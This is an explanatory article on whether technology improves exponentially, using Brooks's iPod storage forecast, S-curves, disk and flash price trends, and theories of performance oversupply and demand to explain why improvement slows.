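# Whether technology improves exponentially, and why improvement often slows once it is good enough

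## Exponential growth, S-curves and the iPod forecast

Many technologies have improved at a fairly steady percentage rate for years or decades. Growth by the same factor in each equal period, such as doubling every year, is called exponential growth. It is easy to project forward by assuming that the factor will hold and multiplying. Eventually, though, growth slows because engineers reach a physical limit, the next gain costs too much, or buyers have enough and stop paying for more. How often this happens, and whether anyone can predict it, matters to every forecast based on a past trend.

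Apple's iPod music player illustrates most of the ideas involved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published the following figures in "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions" (MIT Technology Review, October 2017). They give the storage, in gigabytes (GB), of an iPod that cost $400 or less. A gigabyte held roughly 200 songs.

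| Year | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 |
| 2003 | 20 |
| 2004 | 40 |
| 2006 | 80 |
| 2007 | 160 |

The growth factor of a quantity is the number by which it multiplies over some period; here it is 2 from each row to the next. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If a quantity starts at x0 and doubles every D years, then after t years it has reached

x(t) = x0 × 2^(t/D)

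An increase from 10 GB to 160 GB is a factor of 16, or four doublings. These took five years, so the doubling time D averaged 1.25 years (15 months), a growth factor of about 1.74 a year.

Exponential growth is hard to read on an ordinary chart, because the early values are tiny compared with the later ones. On a chart one metre tall that runs from zero to 160,000 GB, the 160 GB of 2007 would sit one millimetre above the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 80 to 160. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which a forecaster can extend with a ruler. Faster growth makes the line steeper. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, did much the same in the 1960s. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry, he drew a line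 through five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964, and extended it to 1975.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put the interval at one year, and *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) revised the forecast to two years. People also use the name loosely for any steady exponential improvement.

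### Working the forecast

Brooks extended the iPod trend from 2007 to 2017. If storage doubles every year, 160 GB grows to 160 × 2^10 = 163,840 GB in ten years, which Brooks rounds to 160,000 GB. The top iPhone of 2017 had 256 GB, so the unrounded forecast was too high by a factor of 640. That iPhone also cost far more than $400, since Apple (2017) priced the iPhone X from $999 and sold it with either 64 or 256 GB.

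The doublings in the table were slower than one a year. They took 15 months on average, which gives eight doublings in ten years and a forecast of 160 × 2^8 = 40,960 GB. That is still 160 times too high, so Brooks's point holds. But adding three months to the doubling time cut the forecast to a quarter, which shows how sensitive these calculations are to the doubling time.

The mismatch seems to come from an earlier version of the table. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, the blog post behind the magazine essay, listed the same five capacities against five consecutive years, 2003 to 2007. With those dates the doubling time is exactly one year and 160,000 GB follows. The magazine's version has different dates and the same forecast. Brooks joked in the post that Gregor Mendel would have been proud of such data. (Mendel's pea counts are notorious for fitting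 his theory of heredity a little too well.)

Apple's press releases confirm the magazine's dates. For $399, Apple sold a 10 GB iPod in July 2002 (Apple 2002), a 20 GB one in September 2003 (Apple 2003) and a 40 GB one in July 2004 (Apple 2004). The price then dropped to $349, which bought 80 GB in September 2006 (Apple 2006) and 160 GB in September 2007 (Apple 2007). Every row is right, but some models are missing. Two of these also sold for $399: the first iPod, with 5 GB, in 2001 (Apple 2001) and a 15 GB model in April 2003 (Apple 2003). The most important omission is the 60 GB model that Apple sold for $399 in June 2005 (Apple 2005), because it had one and a half times the previous year's capacity rather than twice.

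Including the missing models barely changes the long-run average. Storage doubled five times between October 2001 and September 2007, or once every 14 months. But the pace was uneven. Storage went from 20 to 40 GB in 10 months, then took 26 months to reach 80 GB. Extrapolating from the faster period would have given a forecast of about 655,000 GB for 2017, compared with about 3,900 GB from the slower one.

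### What Brooks used the table for

When Brooks ran CSAIL in the early 2000s, he had to help raise money for more than 90 research groups. He showed sponsors the iPod figures as evidence of how quickly things were changing, then extended the trend a few years and asked what people would do with all that memory in their pockets.

In *The Other Exponentials*, a November 2004 column in MIT Technology Review, Brooks had only two data points for iPod storage, 10 GB in 2003 and 20 GB in early 2004. He wrote that if the annual doubling held up, people would be carrying 20 million GB in 20 years. He turned the trend into a formula, 10 GB × 2^(year − 2003), in *Technology and Other Trends*, a set of slides from about March 2008. The formula gave 40,000 GB for 2015 and 40 million GB for 2025. By the same rule, an iPod would hold the text of every book in the Library of Congress by 2013 and 819,200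 films by 2020. For his own field, Brooks concluded that future robots could carry enormous databases without a network connection.

The slides also show that Brooks smoothed the data. He listed the 60 GB models of 2005 and early 2006, which do not fit a yearly doubling, and wrote "finally" beside the 80 GB model of September 2006, but he still put "Doubling every year" under the list.

By 2017 Brooks was using the same figures as a warning. He uses the name "exponentialism" for the mistake of justifying an argument with an exponential trend and assuming the trend will continue. His magazine essay gives two reasons why such trends end. One is a physical limit. He thought Moore's law was running out because chip components had become so small that quantum effects were taking over. The other is that there is no longer an economic reason to continue. His example is the iPod, which by 2007 could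 hold any reasonable person's music collection.

Both the essay and the blog post also allow that a trend may never have been exponential, and in the blog post Brooks puts progress in AI in that category. TechCrunch (2024) reported that he was still using the iPod example, this time to argue against the assumption that later versions of ChatGPT must keep improving exponentially.

### The S-curve

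Brooks's slides define an exponential by its cause: the rate of change of a thing is proportional to how much of it there already is. In symbols,

dx/dt = kx

where k is a constant. Nothing in this equation ever stops the growth. Real quantities usually have a ceiling, and a social network is an easy case because the world holds a finite number of possible users. Facebook grew exponentially for a while, Brooks told the economist Russ Roberts in an interview for Econlib (2018), but had by then more or less used up everyone in the world.

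The simplest way to put a ceiling L into the equation is to multiply by the share of it that remains:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L)

While x is small beside L, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is practically exponential. As x approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the growth dies away. The result is an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential, slows and levels off. Solving the equation gives the standard formula for it, the logistic curve or sigmoid:

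x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

- x(t) is the performance measure at time t, that is, whatever quantity the chart plots: gigabytes per device, speed, cost per unit.
- L is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens.
- t0 is the inflection point, the moment when the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. At t0 the quantity stands at exactly half the ceiling.
- k sets the pace. Early on, the doubling time is about 0.693/k, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.
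- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The table compares the storage of the largest iPod that Apple sold for $399 or less with two growth curves. One is exponential, with a doubling time of 15 months. The other is an S-curve with assumed values for the ceiling (320 GB), the inflection point (2007) and the growth rate (k = 0.693 a year), so storage almost doubles each year at first.

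| Year | Apple's iPod (GB) | Exponential (GB) | Logistic (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2003 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| 2004 | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| 2005 | 60 | 53 | 64 |
| 2006 | 80 | 92 | 107 |
| 2007 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 2017 | – | 40,960 | 320 |

Up to 2007 the two formulas fit about equally well. The exponential is too low in 2003 and 2004, and the logistic is too high in 2006. By 2017 they differ by a factor of 128. The logistic's yearly growth factor falls from 1.9 at the start to 1.5 in the last year before 2007, but Apple's actual growth factors varied between 1.3 and 2, which is enough to hide this warning sign.

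People in 2007 also had no particular reason to choose a ceiling of 320 GB, which comes from hindsight. An S-curve with a ceiling of 32,000 GB, k of about 0.55 a year and an inflection point in 2016 would have matched the same six points roughly as well as the exponential does.

### Growth of what, and over which years?

The figures so far are for storage at a capped price, but how fast the iPod improved depends on which quality is measured. Between July 2002 and September 2007, storage rose 16-fold, while the battery life Apple advertised for music rose fourfold, from 10 hours to 40. In the last of those years, storage and music playback time both doubled, but video playback time on one charge rose only about 8%, from six and a half hours to seven.

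Even the choice of unit changes the measured growth. Apple advertised the first iPod as holding 1,000 songs and the 2007 model as holding 40,000, a 40-fold increase. Storage grew only 32-fold. The two figures differ because Apple assumed 5 megabytes per song in 2001 and 4 megabytes in 2007.

Chips show the same thing on a larger scale. Moore split the growth in components per chip from 1959 to 1975, about 65,000-fold assuming annual doubling, into its sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines and spacings had raised the density of components about 32-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of roughly 100 to cleverer design of circuits and devices, such as wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Multiplied together, the three factors give 64,000. Although the component count doubled every year, none of these factors did. Chip area doubled about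 every 3.7 years, density from finer lines about every 3.2, and the contribution of clever design about every 2.4.

The claim that technology improves exponentially therefore has no definite meaning until someone names a performance measure and a period. Luke Muehlhauser made a similar complaint in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He kept meeting readers of popular books on the subject who believed that all information technologies improve roughly exponentially all the time. He wrote that this is false unless "roughly exponential" is interpreted very loosely.

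Moore's original forecast was much more careful than the law named after him. His measure in 1965 was the number of components per chip at which each component cost least to make, about 50 at the time. Each component cost more below that number because the cost of the package was spread over too few components, and more above it because too many chips came out faulty. He expected the number to double yearly for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975, and called the rate beyond the short term "a bit more uncertain". In 1975 he reviewed the three factors behind the growth. He saw no reason for larger chips or finer lines to stop contributing, but thought the third factor, clever design, could add at most another factor of four. So he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

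## Why iPod storage stopped doubling

Brooks thought that the doubling stopped because people had enough room for their music, apps, photos and videos. This is easy to believe for music, since at four minutes each, the 40,000 songs that Apple advertised for the 160 GB model would play for 111 days without a repeat. But in the same years, Apple was changing the kind of memory it used, its customers were moving to phones, and music was moving online. Each of these changes could have slowed the doubling even if people still wanted more room.

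### The last years of the classic

Apple named its 2007 disk-based player the iPod classic. In September 2008 it dropped the 160 GB version and sold only a thinner one with 120 GB, for $249. A year later it brought back 160 GB in the thin case at the same price. Apple never raised the capacity again, and it withdrew the classic in September 2014. Trusted Reviews (2014) described the player as completely unchanged for its last five years and fundamentally the same for seven.

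The step back in 2008 is good evidence for Brooks. Apple already had a 160 GB player on sale and evidently thought most buyers would prefer a thinner one. Between 2007 and 2009 the 160 GB classic became slimmer and $100 cheaper, so it still improved, but not in storage. Disks kept getting cheaper after that, so their cost is unlikely to explain why the classic stayed at 160 GB for five more years.

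Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave a different reason for ending the iPod Classic. "We couldn't get the parts any more, not anywhere on Earth," he told a conference in October 2014, according to The Next Web's *iPod Classic was killed because Apple couldn’t get the parts* (2014). He added that a redesign would have taken massive engineering work for very few buyers. He did not say which parts, though the small hard disk is the obvious candidate. A shortage of parts may explain why Apple ended the Classic in 2014, but Apple could evidently still get them in the years when the capacity did not grow.

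According to HuffPost UK's *Apple Killed The iPod Classic Because It Couldn't Buy The Parts*, Cook also said that customers had turned to smartphones or the iPod touch, which was much like an iPhone without the phone. The touch held at most 64 GB at the time. Business Insider's *Tim Cook Reveals The Reason Apple Killed The iPod Classic* mentioned loyal fans who were upset to lose the larger capacity, but there were too few of them to sustain the product.

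### From disks to flash

The iPod classic stored music on a small spinning hard disk. The iPhone and iPod touch use flash memory, which stores data on chips and has no moving parts. In 2005 it was not obvious that flash would win. That year Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* predicted that hard disks would soon move into phones, cameras and household appliances. Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, expected the average American to own 10 to 20 disk drives within a few years. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) found that the opposite had happened.

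Apple made the switch in its smaller players in the same year. It replaced the iPod mini, which had a 4 or 6 GB disk, with the iPod nano, which had 2 or 4 GB of flash, at the same two prices, $199 and $249. Buyers got a third to a half less storage in a much thinner player, and the nano sold very well.

Flash also used less power, read data faster and withstood knocks better. But it cost nearly 10 times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009, according to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a PhysOrg.com article. Apple's prices showed a similar gap in September 2007, when it introduced the 160 GB classic at $349 and a 16 GB iPod touch at $399 on the same day.

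Moving from disk to flash therefore cut storage sharply once, and growth then resumed from the lower level. Partly because of this drop, Brooks's forecast for 2017 was 640 times too high. The largest iPhone of 2007 held 8 GB, a twentieth of the iPod classic's 160 GB. By 2017 the largest iPhone held 256 GB, 32 times as much as in 2007, but doubling every year would have multiplied storage by 1,024, 32 times more than that. The two shortfalls, 20 and 32, multiply to 640. Counted in doublings, the switch from iPod to iPhone accounts for a little under half of the error and slower growth for the rest.

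The largest iPod on sale in October 2017 was a 128 GB touch, so on Brooks's original measure storage had fallen since 2007.

### How fast the iPhone's storage grew

The table gives the largest capacity Apple offered in an iPhone, for each year in which it rose and for 2026. Apple labels the two largest sizes 1 and 2 terabytes (TB), but the table lists them as 1,024 and 2,048 GB so that every step is an exact doubling.

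| Year | Largest iPhone (GB) | Years since the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 8 | – |
| 2008 | 16 | 1 |
| 2009 | 32 | 1 |
| 2011 | 64 | 2 |
| 2014 | 128 | 3 |
| 2016 | 256 | 2 |
| 2018 | 512 | 2 |
| 2021 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,048 | 4 |
| 2026 | 2,048 | – |

Eight doublings in 18 years average one every 27 months, or every 28 to 29 months if the period runs to 2026. The iPod had averaged one every 14 months between 2001 and 2007, so growth continued at about half its former pace. It also slowed within the later period, as the first four doublings took seven years and the next four took eleven.

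These are the most expensive models, and their prices rose. The 8 GB iPhone cost $599 at launch, with a phone contract, and the 2 TB iPhone cost $1,999. Storage grew more slowly at a fixed price. For $399, Apple sold an iPod touch with 16 GB in 2007, 64 GB in 2009, 128 GB in 2015 and 256 GB in 2019. That is four doublings in nearly 12 years, or one every 35 months.

The later growth in storage counts against the wider part of Brooks's explanation. If 160 GB had been enough for everyone's apps, photos and videos as well as their music, Apple would have had little reason to go past it. Yet iThinkDifferent's *iPhone 17 lineup starts at 256GB storage, Pro Max adds 2TB option* reported that even the cheapest iPhone 17 came with 256 GB. It seems that Brooks was right about the music player, and that people needed more storage once their phone was also their camera, games console and film library.

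Streaming and online storage reduced the need for space on the phone, because a song or photo on a distant server takes up little or no room there. They came too late to explain why the classic's storage stopped growing, because Spotify reached the United States in July 2011 and Apple opened iCloud that October. But they could have slowed the growth of phone storage. The largest iPhone's storage doubled three times in the four years to 2011 and only four times in the next ten. The timing fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, since the price of flash and Apple's own pricing also affected storage in those years.

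There is better evidence that storage moved elsewhere. *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, by the online storage company Backblaze, cites estimates by the research firm IDC that the data on the world's hard disks grew sixfold between 2009 and 2022. Makers of laptops and portable players were abandoning hard disks in those years, so most of the growth was probably in data centres.

People's storage needs still vary widely. In the comments on MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro's $100 Price Increase is Actually $300* (2026), one reader asked who needs more than 256 GB. Another said they needed 1 TB because they often travel to countries with poor mobile coverage or data caps, where they can't rely on streaming.

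### What a gigabyte cost

Kryder's law, the disk version of Moore's law, is the observation that the amount of data on a given area of disk grows exponentially. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that this density would keep rising by about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, a 2.5-inch drive (the laptop size) with two disks inside would hold about 40 TB in 2020 and cost about $40. The PhysOrg.com article on the study gave 14 TB instead. The two figures may differ because they start from different drives. At 40% a year, 500 GB grows to about 14 TB in ten years, while about 1 TB in 2009 grows to 40 TB by 2020.

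Both forecasts were far too high. The largest 2.5-inch drive in 2020 was a 5 TB model that Seagate had released in October 2016, according to StorageNewsletter. It used five disks, so a two-disk drive of the same density would have held 2 TB, a twentieth of the larger forecast. Western Digital (2024) later reached 6 TB, but only by adding a sixth disk. One version sold for $184.99, according to Windows Central's *Western Digital portable HDDs are now more appealing than ever*. That is about $31 per terabyte, compared with the $1 forecast for 2020.

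The forecast was already failing by 2014. The Register reported that typical 2.5-inch drives then held 500 GB per disk. To meet it, they would need 20 TB per disk by 2020, a 40-fold increase in six years, or about 85% a year. The Register attributed the slowdown to the growing difficulty and expense of packing more data onto each disk. It also cited a calculation by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, that disk storage cost about seven times as much as it would have if prices had kept falling at their pre-2010 rate. The slowdown had begun before floods in Thailand disrupted disk production in late 2011.

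Demand also played a part. Shilov (2024), in *Not Dead Yet*, attributed the near halt in 2.5-inch disk development to laptops moving to flash. Kryder and Kim had correctly concluded that solid-state memory would struggle to match disks on cost per terabyte in 2020, but laptop makers switched anyway, for much the same reasons as Apple.

Meanwhile the price of disk storage kept falling, though slowly. Backblaze, which mostly bought the larger 3.5-inch drives that data centres use, paid $0.114 per gigabyte in 2009 and $0.0144 in November 2022, a fall of about 14% a year. The price more than halved in the five years after the company announced in 2017 that prices could hardly go any lower. Over the same five years the largest 2.5-inch drive stayed at 5 TB.

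Flash prices fell faster than disk prices. In 2009, flash cost nearly ten times as much as disk, which puts it somewhere between $1 and $2 per gigabyte, depending on the disk price used. By around the start of 2025, flash drives averaged just under $0.079 per gigabyte, according to Computer Weekly's *Flash drive prices bump along as SAS HDDs gain mystery bounce*.

| Measure | Period | Change | Time to double or halve |
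|---|---|---|---|
| Largest iPod for $399 or less | 2001–2007 | 32-fold rise | 14 months |
| Largest iPhone | 2007–2025 | 256-fold rise | 27 months |
| Disk price per GB, as forecast in 2009 | 2009–2020 | 200-fold fall | 17 months |
| Disk price per GB, as paid | 2009–2022 | 8-fold fall | 56 months |
| Flash price per GB | 2009–2025 | 14- to 25-fold fall | 40 to 48 months |

The forecast row starts from the PhysOrg.com price of about $100 for a 500 GB drive and ends at $40 for 40 TB.

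These prices also help us judge whether Apple held storage back by overcharging for it. The markup was large. In September 2025 Apple charged $200 to go from 512 GB to 1 TB on an iPhone 17 Pro, judging by the prices MacRumors gives. Around then, a complete 1 TB flash drive for a computer cost $59, according to UNIAN's *Про дешеві SSD можна забути, обсяг 2026 року вже розпроданий*. Apple's customers paid roughly seven times as much per gigabyte, although flash for a phone is not quite the same product.

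A high markup discourages people from buying a larger model, but it slows growth only if the markup keeps rising. There is little sign of that at the top of the range, where the largest iPhone's storage rose 32-fold between 2009 and early 2025, slightly more than the price of flash fell. But at the bottom of the range, each new flagship iPhone from 2009 to 2015 started at 16 GB, while the largest capacity quadrupled and flash became much cheaper. Keeping the basic model's storage low gave people a reason to pay for more, so Apple's pricing probably held back the storage many people had, though not the maximum available.

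### The shortage of 2026

Then the price of flash rose steeply. AI data centres need large amounts of flash for storage, and their processors need a fast working memory called high-bandwidth memory. The Korea Herald's *NAND prices surge as Korean memory giants prioritize HBM* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK hynix, the two largest flash makers, had shifted their effort towards high-bandwidth memory and planned to make less flash in 2026 than in 2025. The contract price of one common flash chip, which is the price large customers pay, rose 64.8% in January. AI servers had made hard disks scarce too, and Evertiq's *AI server build-outs drive NAND revenue up 23.8% in 4Q25* (2026) reported that customers were switching from disks to flash, which made flash even scarcer.

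By August TrendForce, the research firm behind many of these figures, estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that flash and working memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending for the year. Contract prices for some flash drives quadrupled in a year, according to Sozinov's *SSD prices explode by 303 % in a year*. In September Apple priced the 1 TB iPhone 18 Pro $300 higher than its predecessor and the 2 TB Pro Max $500 higher, but the 256 GB Pro only $100 higher. Apple also raised the price of the two-year-old iPhone 16 by $100, at a time of year when it used to discount older models, according to BGR's *iPhone 18 Pro Vs. iPhone Duo* (2026).

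The rise may not last. Flash prices on the open market fell about 20% in two weeks in November, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026). Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders, and high prices had led many consumers to put off buying new devices.

Storage per phone has not simply followed these prices. In March TrendForce expected the average smartphone's storage to grow by 4.8% in 2026 despite the shortage and rising flash prices, according to Android Authority's *The average smartphone will get more storage in 2026, despite price hikes* (2026). Flash makers were phasing out their smallest chips, and AI models that run on the phone take up 40 to 60 GB. UDN's *NAND Flash明年供需反轉* (2026) reported that in November the firm predicted contract prices for flash would start to fall in 2027, but device manufacturers, still trying to control their costs,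 would sharply reduce the storage in each device.

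## How buyers' needs can end an improvement trend

Sufficient performance is the level of a given quality above which most buyers will not pay for more. For example, a buyer whose music player has too little storage will pay a lot for more. As storage grows, the songs that still don't fit are the ones the buyer plays least, so each doubling is worth less to them than the one before. The maker still has to pay for each doubling, and once the next one would bring in less than it costs, the firm does better to make the player cheaper, smaller or easier to use.

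An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose ten million buyers have music libraries whose sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 10 GB and a standard deviation of a factor of two. About two-thirds of them have between 5 and 20 GB of music. Suppose also that anyone whose library does not fit on a player would pay $50 for twice the storage, on top of what the extra memory costs to make.

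| Player (GB) | Buyers whose whole library fits | Buyers who gain from a doubling | Extra income from that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | $250 million |
| 20 | 84% | 16% | $79 million |
| 40 | 98% | 2.3% | $11 million |
| 80 | 99.9% | 0.13% | $0.7 million |

If each doubling costs $20 million to develop, the firm should go from 10 to 20 GB and from 20 to 40, then stop. Even if each doubling costs half as much to develop as the last, the firm gets only one step further, to 80 GB. The income from each doubling falls by a factor of 3, then 7, then 17, and development costs would have to fall just as fast to keep the doubling going.

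At 40 GB, the firm has better uses for its engineers, such as making the case thinner. Every buyer can enjoy a thinner case, but only one in 44 has any use for more storage. If a thinner case is worth just $5 to each buyer, it brings in $50 million, over four times as much as doubling the storage again.

In this example, 10 GB is already enough for half the buyers, but the next two doublings still pay well because enough buyers need more, half of them before the first doubling and 16% before the second. A trend can therefore continue after most buyers have lost interest in further improvement.

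Libraries also grow. If they doubled every year along with storage, the percentages in the table would never change and doubling storage would stay profitable. If they grew by 25% a year while storage doubled, 99.9% of libraries would fit after about four and a half years instead of three. So growth in buyers' needs only postpones the end of the trend, unless those needs grow as fast as the technology improves.

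### Christensen's disk drives

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, used the term performance oversupply for products that improve beyond what their buyers can use. His best-known evidence comes from computer disk drives. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he compiled the specifications of every model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994. For each type of computer, he compared the growth rate of the median-priced machine's disk capacity, which he treated as the capacity users demanded, with that of the average capacity of new drives of the size used in those machines.

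| Computer | Drive size | Growth in capacity demanded, per year | Growth in capacity supplied, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | 14-inch | 15% | 22% |
| Minicomputer | 8-inch | 25% | over 40% |
| Desktop PC | 5.25-inch | 25% | 50% |

Over ten years, growth of 25% a year multiplies capacity by about 9, and growth of 50% a year multiplies it by about 58.

This gave smaller drives a chance to compete. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes (MB), while a 5.25-inch drive held 10 MB and cost four times as much per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no use for the smaller drive, but it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited makers of desktop computers. At the growth rates in the table, a drive that starts with a sixth of the capacity a minicomputer needs will have enough in about ten years. From then on, buyers can choose the smaller drive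 without giving up capacity they would use.

The same thing happened next to the disk maker Seagate. In early 1985 it showed customers a 3.5-inch prototype with 20 MB. The desktop computer makers wanted 40 or 60 MB for their next machines, so Seagate cancelled the project. By 1988, 3.5-inch drives could hold as much as desktop users demanded, and Seagate began selling them that year. Many of its drives came with frames for mounting them in a 5.25-inch slot, so those buyers can't have cared much about the smaller size.

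Oversupply drove every maker of 14-inch drives out of the business as buyers switched to smaller drives, but the amount of data that fit on a square inch of disk kept growing. It rose 22,000-fold between 1967 and 1995, doubling about every two years.

Christensen may have measured buyers' budgets rather than their needs. He reports that the price of a megabyte fell by about 5% a quarter, or 19% a year, for more than twenty years. A buyer who spent the same sum on storage every year would have got 23% more capacity each time, which is very close to the 25% growth he found for minicomputers and desktop PCs. Those buyers may have had a fixed budget. They were unwilling to pay for faster growth, which is what matters to a manufacturer, but they might still have had a use for it.

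### What firms compete on next

The same product can exceed buyers' needs more than once. Christensen (1997), in *Patterns in the evolution of product competition*, described the same sequence in disk drives, hydraulic excavators, executive education and diabetes care. Firms first competed on functionality, or how well the product did its main job. Once several rivals offered more functionality than customers could use, improving it further won few sales, and firms competed on reliability instead. When several products were reliable enough, competition moved to convenience, and then to price.

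The later history of the iPod classic only loosely fits the idea that firms improve convenience and price one after the other, because Apple made the player thinner and cheaper at the same time in 2008. It fits well with the more general idea that firms move on to another quality when buyers have enough of the first.

In *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, the ninth chapter of his book, Christensen also argued that oversupply creates an opening for a disruptive technology, one that enters at the bottom of a market and works its way up. His forecasts were mixed at best. He and a colleague, Joseph Bower, suggested that the 1.8-inch disk drive, the size later used in the iPod, would displace firms that stayed with 2.5-inch drives, but the 1.8-inch drive disappeared instead. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* recalls that in June 2007 he predicted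 that the iPhone would fail and repeated that the iPod was doomed; the iPod did decline, largely because of the iPhone.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about oversupply in 77 examples that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used in two books. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015) reports that in 60 of them, or 78%, the experts thought the established firms had not exceeded their customers' needs and were not likely to. A doctor who was asked about surgery wondered what exceeding patients' needs would mean: "too little risk of death?" Often needs had grown along with performance.

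Some of the 60 cases are weak evidence about oversupply, because in 24 of the 77 cases the experts doubted that the established product had been improving much. Excluding those 24, oversupply occurred in at most 17 of the remaining 53 cases, or about a third. These figures rest on experts' opinions, and some experts may have been thinking of demanding customers when others already had enough. But Christensen and Raynor chose the examples themselves, so oversupply is probably no more common elsewhere. Rapid improvement alone is therefore not enough reason to expect a product to exceed its buyers' needs.

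### Why firms may keep improving a product that is good enough

Adner and Levinthal, in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (2001), found that firms may still offer more performance when buyers will hardly pay for it, depending on competition. In their computer simulation, each buyer has a minimum performance, below which the product is useless to them at any price, and a highest price they would pay for a product that just meets that minimum.

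Let F be the product's performance, F0 the buyer's minimum and P0 the price they would pay at that minimum. The benefit B of a product that meets the minimum, and the highest price P the buyer will then pay, are

B = F − F0 + 1

P = P0 × B^(a/(1 − a))

where a sets how much the buyer cares about performance compared with price. In the runs that Adner and Levinthal present, a is 0.2, so P grows with the fourth root of B. Someone who would pay $100 for a barely acceptable product would pay $119 for one that is a unit better and $132 for one that is two units better. The fifteenth extra unit adds only about $3, bringing the price to $200.

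The simulation has 100 buyers, whose minimums range from 1 to 20. Two firms start with the same crude product, which has a performance of 2 and costs 4 to make. In each of 100 periods, a firm can improve the product, cut its cost, do some of both, or do nothing. A full product improvement adds 1 to performance and 0.2 to cost, while a full cost improvement cuts cost by 5%. Each firm chooses the option it expects to be most profitable in the next period, and sells at 20% above cost.

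In a typical run, hardly anyone would take the first product even for free, so both firms begin by improving performance, and the price rises. From about period 12 they focus on cutting costs to reach buyers who like the product but find it too expensive. After period 33 nearly everyone has enough performance, yet it keeps rising while the price stays roughly level. This is possible because a 5% saving on a cost of 4 is 0.2, which is what one more unit of performance costs.

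The competing firms keep improving their products because buyers who would pay almost nothing extra for a better product will still choose it over a worse one at the same price. A firm that stops improving loses its customers to its rival. Adner and Levinthal call the resulting products "luxurious bargains". Their real-world example is the personal computer, whose average price stayed around $2,000 between 1992 and 1996 while computing power more than quadrupled. When they ran the simulation with a single firm, it stopped innovating altogether in period 50.

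This is a serious objection to the idea that improvement ends when people have enough. But the result depends partly on the simulation's assumptions. Performance is a single number, so a firm cannot win customers with a thinner or more reliable product. Everyone also considers buying again in every period. Adner and Levinthal note that the last phase would not appear if a fixed group of people each bought only once. And because each improvement adds a fixed amount, performance can never grow exponentially. One more unit is a 50% gain on a performance of 2 but only 5% on a performance of 20. The simulation can explain why firms keep improving a product, but it doesn't show that performance would keep doubling.

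The iPod classic, unchanged for its last five years, looks more like the product of the single firm. Apple had rivals, but many of the customers the classic lost were moving to other Apple products, so the company had little reason to spend money winning them back.

### Who pays for the next step

In *Supply, demand, and technological progress* (2014), Vipul Naik argued that an exponential trend needs enough buyers willing to pay the necessary price at every stage, because a distant goal, however valuable, will not attract commercial investment unless the steps toward it are also profitable.

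His example is a product that costs $10 to make. If 30 people each pay $100 for it, the firm earns $2,700, and cutting the cost to $5 adds only $150. If 300 people would pay $10 each, the firm earns nothing at first, and the same cut adds $1,500. People who would pay only $1 contribute nothing, because they still won't buy at $5. So the large group of people with modest means, who would pay $10, contributes most to funding the cut. The next cut needs another group, usually larger and willing to pay less. If that group is missing, progress can stall even though much poorer buyers would benefit from a far cheaper product.

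Exponential growth would be easiest to sustain if people always wanted, say, three times whatever they had. A doubling would then be as attractive at 1,000 GB as at 1 GB, and demand would never weaken. Naik thought this was a bad description of how people behave. In the 1990s he had filled a 270 MB disk with ordinary documents and a few games. By 2014 he had 500 GB, enough for an offline copy of Wikipedia, and he no longer felt any urgency to get more. A few friends told him they would pay between $45 and $85 for a 1 TB USB stick, at a time when $85 bought about 128 GB, an eighth as much storage.

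He concluded that the incentives for further innovation seemed low. Flash memory nevertheless kept getting cheaper, and by September 2025 a 1 TB flash drive for a computer cost $59, according to UNIAN. The drive is a slightly different product, but it uses the same kind of memory and falls within the range his friends named. Sales of USB sticks did not have to fund this improvement alone, because phone makers, laptop makers and data centre operators were also buying flash. Forecasters judging whether buyers will pay for the next improvement therefore have to count everyone who uses the underlying technology.

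Weak demand also has a milder effect than a forecaster might fear. Naik pointed out that knowledge is cheap to keep, so once a firm has learned to make something for less, it can go on doing so after demand weakens. Satisfied buyers are therefore likely to bring a plateau rather than a decline. (Prices can still rise for other reasons, as flash prices did in 2026.)

One reader replied that when people stop spending money on storage, they spend it on something else, which speeds up progress there. As long as society spends a steady share of a growing economy on research, technology as a whole should keep improving exponentially, and that should eventually lead to progress in the neglected field too.

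The reader calculated how long a pause would delay progress. Suppose total research spending doubles every ten years, and computing gets half its usual share for a decade before returning to normal. If progress depends only on cumulative spending, a level of computing that would have arrived in 2044 arrives in 2045 instead. By 2044 annual spending would be eight times what it was in 2014, so less than a year of it would make up for the decade's shortfall.

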